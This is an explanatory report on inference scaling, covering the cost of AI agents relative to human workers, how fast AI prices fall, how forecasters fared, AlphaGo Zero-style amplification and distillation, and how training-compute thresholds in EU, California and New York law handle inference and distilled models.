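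Woodruff's estimate that AI costs 3% of the human price is probably too low for typical work. Agents may succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for them, and the main calculation leaves out failures. If half of all attempts fail and cost as much as the successes, each success costs 6% of the human price. Wiblin adds that METR's human testers are new to each codebase, while someone who knows it well might sometimes finish in a tenth of the time. Together, the two corrections would raise the 3% to about 60%. The corrections would affect the trend only if they had grown over time, and Woodruff still found no upward trend when including failures. The prices are also estimates, and differences in the software around each model could have changed its token use.

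A more serious uncertainty is whether models become more expensive relative to humans on longer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's round figures for software and hacking tasks imply that token use rises about a thousandfold between an hour's work and a week's, while human working time rises about fortyfold. On those figures, the ratio of a given model's cost to a human's would be about 25 times higher on the week-long task. Prices would have to fall by the same factor for agents to do a week's work at the ratio they now achieve on an hour's. Woodruff found no such rise among successful runs, but models rarely succeed on the longest tasks, and the runs that do succeed are likely to be the cheap ones.

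Ord's essay asked METR for data on more models, a check of the OpenAI prices and a plot of hourly cost over time. Woodruff's analysis, which Ord commented on in draft, supplies much of this. It is better evidence than Ord's essay for the period it covers, and it removes most of the reason to discount METR's trend because of cost.

If using AI for a task costs 3% as much as paying a person, a company could spend about 30 times as much on the AI before the costs were equal. Wiblin describes this as a one-off opportunity, after which progress would return to its earlier rate. Since the measured trend is steeper at larger budgets, forecasts based on cheap runs may underestimate progress on the few tasks for which companies are willing to spend that much.

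### From demonstration to affordable use

Cost still delays the use of results that a laboratory can reach only at an extreme price. If the first success costs *G* times as much as a person and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the wait in years is

log *G* / log *r*

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, much faster than the fourfold annual fall Ord used.

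| Annual fall in cost | Wait for a 10-fold gap | Wait for a 100-fold gap | Wait for a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (Ord) | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 5-fold (Epoch AI's low figure) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's high figure) | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 13-fold (Roodman) | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |

Individual cases vary widely around the average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series needed about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, a roughly 725-fold decline (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). A 13-fold annual fall would have cut the cost only about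 47-fold over 18 months. Small, distilled models may be unusually well suited to science questions with short answers, so this case is a poor guide to how soon long projects will become cheap.

Cheaper chips account for little of the decline in AI prices. According to Wiblin, the price of a given amount of computing power fell by about 30% a year over the past decade. If that rate held during the period Roodman studied, better models and software must have lowered prices about ninefold a year. Wiblin reports that renting an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, became about 50% more expensive between December 2025 and mid-2026, as demand outgrew supply. A chip shortage can therefore slow the fall in AI prices, but it would have to be severe to stop it.

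o3's score of 88% on ARC-AGI in December 2024, at about 1,000 times the human cost, allows a direct check on Ord's expectations. Ord guessed that it would take less than six years for that performance to reach a near-human price. In December 2025 ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% by GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a puzzle, about 390 times cheaper than the o3 run. This was still two to four times the human cost, a gap that would take another four to six months to close at Roodman's rate.

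Ord's guess was right, but the wait was much shorter than even the 13-fold rate implied. This was partly because the original run was wasteful, using about 170 times the compute of o3's cheaper run to gain 12 points. Developers also had strong reasons to pursue ARC-AGI, a famous target. Forecasters who rely on a record price can greatly overestimate the delay if most of the money went on the last few points.

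### The record so far

In a February 2026 discussion of his essays, Ord wrote that he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027 rather than in 2026. He thought RL could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He also expected time horizons to keep rising, partly because of higher inference spending. Fast progress in 2026 therefore doesn't contradict his forecast. A better test is whether the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps its pace through 2027. Epoch AI reports that the index's highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared.

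Ord's forecasts depend on more than compute. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that planners should use probability distributions that span decades, because the evidence can't support a single date. In an interview recorded in July, he gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, by which he means systems that can, among other things, at least double the pace of science. His 80% interval ran from about three years away to more than a century away. He stressed that current methods work best where a program can check the answer, and that nobody knows how many more abilities AI will need.

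Other forecasters shortened their timelines during 2026. In January, Wiblin argued that inference scaling might account for more than half of the gains in 2025 and that AI was on course to become uneconomical. By July, Woodruff's analysis and companies' willingness to pay had persuaded him that inference costs wouldn't be a major constraint for the next few years. He moved his expected date for artificial general intelligence about a year earlier, and thought this shift was typical of the people he follows. But he gave four other reasons, including the earlier arrival of useful agents and the jump with Mythos, so the argument about costs explains only part of the change. AI's poor results at running real businesses pushed him towards a later date.

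The most systematic check of AI forecasts is Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which scored 18 months of them in October. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. Company leaders tended to overestimate progress slightly, and Todd's own forecast of AI revenue may also prove too high.

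Todd attributes many of his misses to uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began with reasoning models in 2024 would last. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He thinks pre-training, RL, inference compute and better software for agents all kept contributing. This is evidence against treating the arrival of reasoning models as a single jump. It is weaker evidence about Ord's claims on cost, because FrontierMath scores don't reflect whether the answers cost cents or thousands of dollars.

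## What inference scaling implies for compute governance

Governments use training compute to decide which AI models need special oversight, partly because developers can estimate it before a model is finished. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord asked what happens to this approach if progress comes from scaling inference instead. His answer depends on whether a company spends the extra inference on users' tasks, where the cost recurs with every task, or inside the laboratory, to help train the next model.

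### Extra inference for users

A company that has just trained a model can use the same chips to run it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2024 that those chips could run millions of copies. Ord pointed out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, the chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a new model has less immediate effect on the world.

The figure of "millions" looks about right. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's newest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate 500 million tokens a second on long agent tasks with a large open model. At 35 tokens a second each, that is about 14 million tasks at once. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the time, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A company with that share could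 run roughly four or five million tasks at once if it used all its chips for them.

However, the 1% figure exaggerates the contrast with pre-training. Under the standard recipe, ten times more pre-training compute makes a model about three times larger, and larger models need more compute to run. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute usually takes 10 to 100 times more training compute, which means a model 3 to 10 times larger. With the same compute, the inference-scaled model could then do 3% to 10% as many tasks as the equally capable larger model. Developers now train smaller models on more text than the recipe suggests, which moves the figure back towards 1%.

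Ord also thought the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and politicians time to study them before they spread. But the cost of matching o3's record on ARC-AGI fell quickly, and agents cost little to run on METR's software tasks, so any such delay would probably be short and limited to the hardest tasks.

Someone who downloads a model's published weights (the parameters needed to run it), or steals private ones, avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-sized model are a trillion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and answering takes about two, so total inference compute exceeds training compute after about 30 billion answers. With 100 times more tokens per answer, this happens after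 about 300 million answers. Free weights are then worth much less to anyone who wants to serve many customers.

In October 2025, Ord published a revised version with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that adds an exception. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few answers. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one with 10,000 times more inference costs $100. Heavy spending on a few tasks could therefore make more models dangerous, including some with published weights. This weakens the case for relaxing security, since the misuse governments fear most doesn't require serving many customers.

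Extra inference also makes access to AI less equal. Ord contrasts this with Andy Warhol's remark that no amount of money can buy a better Coke, and notes that OpenAI already charged ten times more for access to its most inference-heavy model. A shortage of chips would widen the gap. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. It expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, though these may soon match today's best. The demand estimate is very uncertain because it is based on token counts, and the size of the models that produced the tokens is unknown.

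Ord's last point about serving users is that inference can run in many places, whereas training works best with the chips close together. He inferred that governments would find it harder to track AI by watching the largest data centres, and that export controls on chips would become less effective. The technical premise is sound. In Epoch AI's calculation, a trillion-parameter model runs on single racks of 72 chips, and about 48,000 such racks had been sold by the end of 2025. But there is little sign that companies have built smaller sites as a result. Epoch AI says the largest cloud companies are still rushing to build massive data centres.

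### Can inference carry a model past a threshold?

Ord's best-known example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. Under his rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A 10,000-fold increase in inference is therefore worth 2.8 tenfold increases in pre-training, which makes the model equivalent to one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The published range for this ratio, 0.5 to 1, gives 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP.

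Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument on newer models. He found that it takes 1.4 tenfold increases in inference to match one tenfold increase in training, which gives about 7 × 10^26, close to Ord's estimate. The ratio between his token counts gives about 3 × 10^27. But his measurement covers only one tenfold increase in training, and Ord's example requires about three. He also found plateaus in every period, which suggests that many models would stop improving before they could use 10,000 times more inference.

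Ord cited o3 as evidence that plateaus were moving, because it used 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini on ARC-AGI. But that compares two different models, and the compute used in the two o3 runs differed only about 170-fold.

A much smaller increase would matter in the European Union, where the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP needs only 10 to 100 times more inference to perform like one at the threshold, and Ruiloba Portilla observed a gap of this size on science questions. There is therefore better evidence for the threat to the EU threshold than for the jump to 10^27.

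How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. Training compute is still a useful guide for finding the most advanced models. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with more compute scored higher at any given token budget. It is less reliable for finding every model that can help someone make a weapon, because that level of danger is fixed and extra inference lets models trained with less compute reach it.

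Ruiloba Portilla concluded that thresholds remain useful. He did the work as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement based on such thresholds. His data are public, but they are too sparse to show whether the exchange rate is changing, and they leave out repeated sampling.

### Extra inference inside training

The simplest way to use extra inference in training is to produce better data. A model can attempt many proofs or programs, a checker can reject the failures, and the developer can train the next model on the rest. Ord thought this could relieve a shortage of good text. As evidence of the shortage, he cited court documents showing that Meta trained on LibGen, a collection of pirated books, because it couldn't match GPT-4 otherwise.

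Repeating a similar process many times could have a larger effect. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without human examples:

1. It starts with a network that looks at a position, gives a probability for each possible move and estimates who will win. At first the network knows nothing about the game.
2. A search program explores possible moves and replies, consulting the network thousands of times. This "amplifies" the network: the two together play better than the network alone, but at a much higher cost. They play 25,000 games against themselves.
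3. Training adjusts the network so that its immediate choice of moves is closer to what the search found, and its predictions are closer to the results of the games. This is the distillation step.
4. The cycle begins again with the improved network, which makes the next search stronger.

Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, by 100 games to zero. Its performance levelled off after 40 days and, by Ord's calculation, about 1,160 rounds. With search, its rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional.

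Distillation had therefore turned a great deal of search into quick judgement, but search during play still added 2,130 rating points. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated that far below its opponent would be expected to win about one game in 200,000. Even in the most successful example, the best performance still depended on heavy inference.

For a language model, long reasoning would take the place of search. A developer would train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, then let that model reason at length and repeat. Ord thought each round might take much less time than a new pre-training run. If so, AI could improve faster than forecasts based on pre-training suggest, and the developer could have a much stronger model before anyone outside knew about it.

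He was unsure whether it would work. The process might level off quickly, need ever larger models or take years of engineering. It might also work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. Every game of Go has a winner, so the training signal is exact, but most language tasks have no such check. The GovAI version expresses more doubt than the original because, by October 2025, no laboratory was known to have used the method successfully on language models.

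The evidence since then is indirect. Ruiloba Portilla found that models were shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size the standard recipe recommends for their training compute. He also found that the cost of running a common set of benchmarks at a given score was falling about 73-fold a year, though his estimates varied enormously with the method. He concluded that the preconditions for the loop were in place. These trends show that the loop has become cheaper to run, but not that anyone runs it, because a company would also want small, cheap models just to serve customers. Laboratories do distil long reasoning into cheaper models, but a single round of distillation is not a cycle that keeps producing stronger ones.

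### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act and the two main American state laws all count training compute, but not the inference compute used to run a finished model on users' tasks.

| Law | Training-compute threshold | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can designate models below the line |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
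| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue |

EU law presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk", and requires the provider to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) count inference used to generate private training data toward the threshold. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The inference in a training loop like AlphaGo Zero's would therefore add to the total, as Ord said it would.

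But developers don't have to count the compute used to train a parent model when they distil a new model from it. Suppose training the parent took 10^26 FLOP, generating its answers took 2 × 10^24, and training a new model on those answers took 4 × 10^24. The new model's total is 6 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold, however much it learned from its parent. If the developer had instead continued training the parent's weights, the earlier 10^26 would have counted. The guidelines also let another company train an existing model to reason for longer without becoming its provider, as long as this takes less than a third of the original training compute.

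The European Commission can close some of these gaps case by case. According to its *General FAQ*, it can designate a model below the compute threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 gives regulators no such power. Anthropic has stated, as reported by backslashN, that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, those models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model.

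The Commission's guidelines also partly address Ord's concern about hidden models. He wrote that the EU's rules apply only once a company places a model on the EU market, but the guidelines extend them to models used internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. It is less clear whether the rules would cover a model used only to write training data for its successor. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the rules mean.

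California requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This gives officials some information about unreleased models, but it doesn't let outside researchers test them. The public still depends largely on what companies choose to disclose.

### Changing the rules

In February 2025, Ord wrote that inference scaling would "derail" governance by compute thresholds. In the October version, he wrote that it could "potentially undermine" them, and argued against simply abandoning them. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference scaling, so the most capable models will probably still be above the thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla's results support this weaker claim.

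A threshold that included inference would be hard to apply, because the same model could be above it for one user and below it for another. Ord instead suggests testing what models can do with large inference budgets. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can follow to show compliance with the EU AI Act, already calls for risk assessments to consider the compute available at inference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's testing rules list adjusting inference compute as one way to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, and call for tests to match what potential misusers could do. Companies that sign the code must also give outside evaluators adequate resources, which can include compute budgets, according to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment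 External Safety Testing* (2025).

The code doesn't settle how large the budget should be. AISI's hacking tests cost about $10 per attempt at 50 million tokens. At that price, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks cost about $10,000, and allowing 100 times as many tokens per attempt would raise the total to about $1 million. A leading company can afford this, but a test at $1,000 per attempt is still weak evidence of what an attacker willing to spend $100,000 could do. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, regulators should treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's capability.

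Regulators also need people to check the tests. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

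Ord's second suggestion is a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose training lets them use a lot of inference. He acknowledged that this would make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear. Reasoning training is now so common that the lower threshold would apply to most new language models. MIRI's proposed agreement is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those above 10^22, and set a separate limit of 10^23 for post-training.

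Political pressure in the EU comes from the opposite problem, that the threshold may cover too many models. The think tank interface estimated that the 10^25 line would cover about 33 models, while the code's drafters had expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. One figure counts models and the other counts companies, but the number of models over the line is growing. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more models would soon pass the line and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it. The Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the line would put fewer ordinary models under the strictest rules, but it would also leave out more models that become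 dangerous with heavy inference. The Commission would then have to rely more on designating individual models, which requires the kind of testing that its small unit has to oversee.

The third option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. Ord thought hidden models might justify this, since a company's duties could cover everything it develops, released or not. The revenue tests in California and New York are a step in that direction, but both states' laws still use training compute to define a frontier model. A rule based only on the company would avoid the problems with distillation and with models just below the compute threshold. But it would need a way to cover a small company, or a group using published weights, that spends heavily on a few dangerous tasks.
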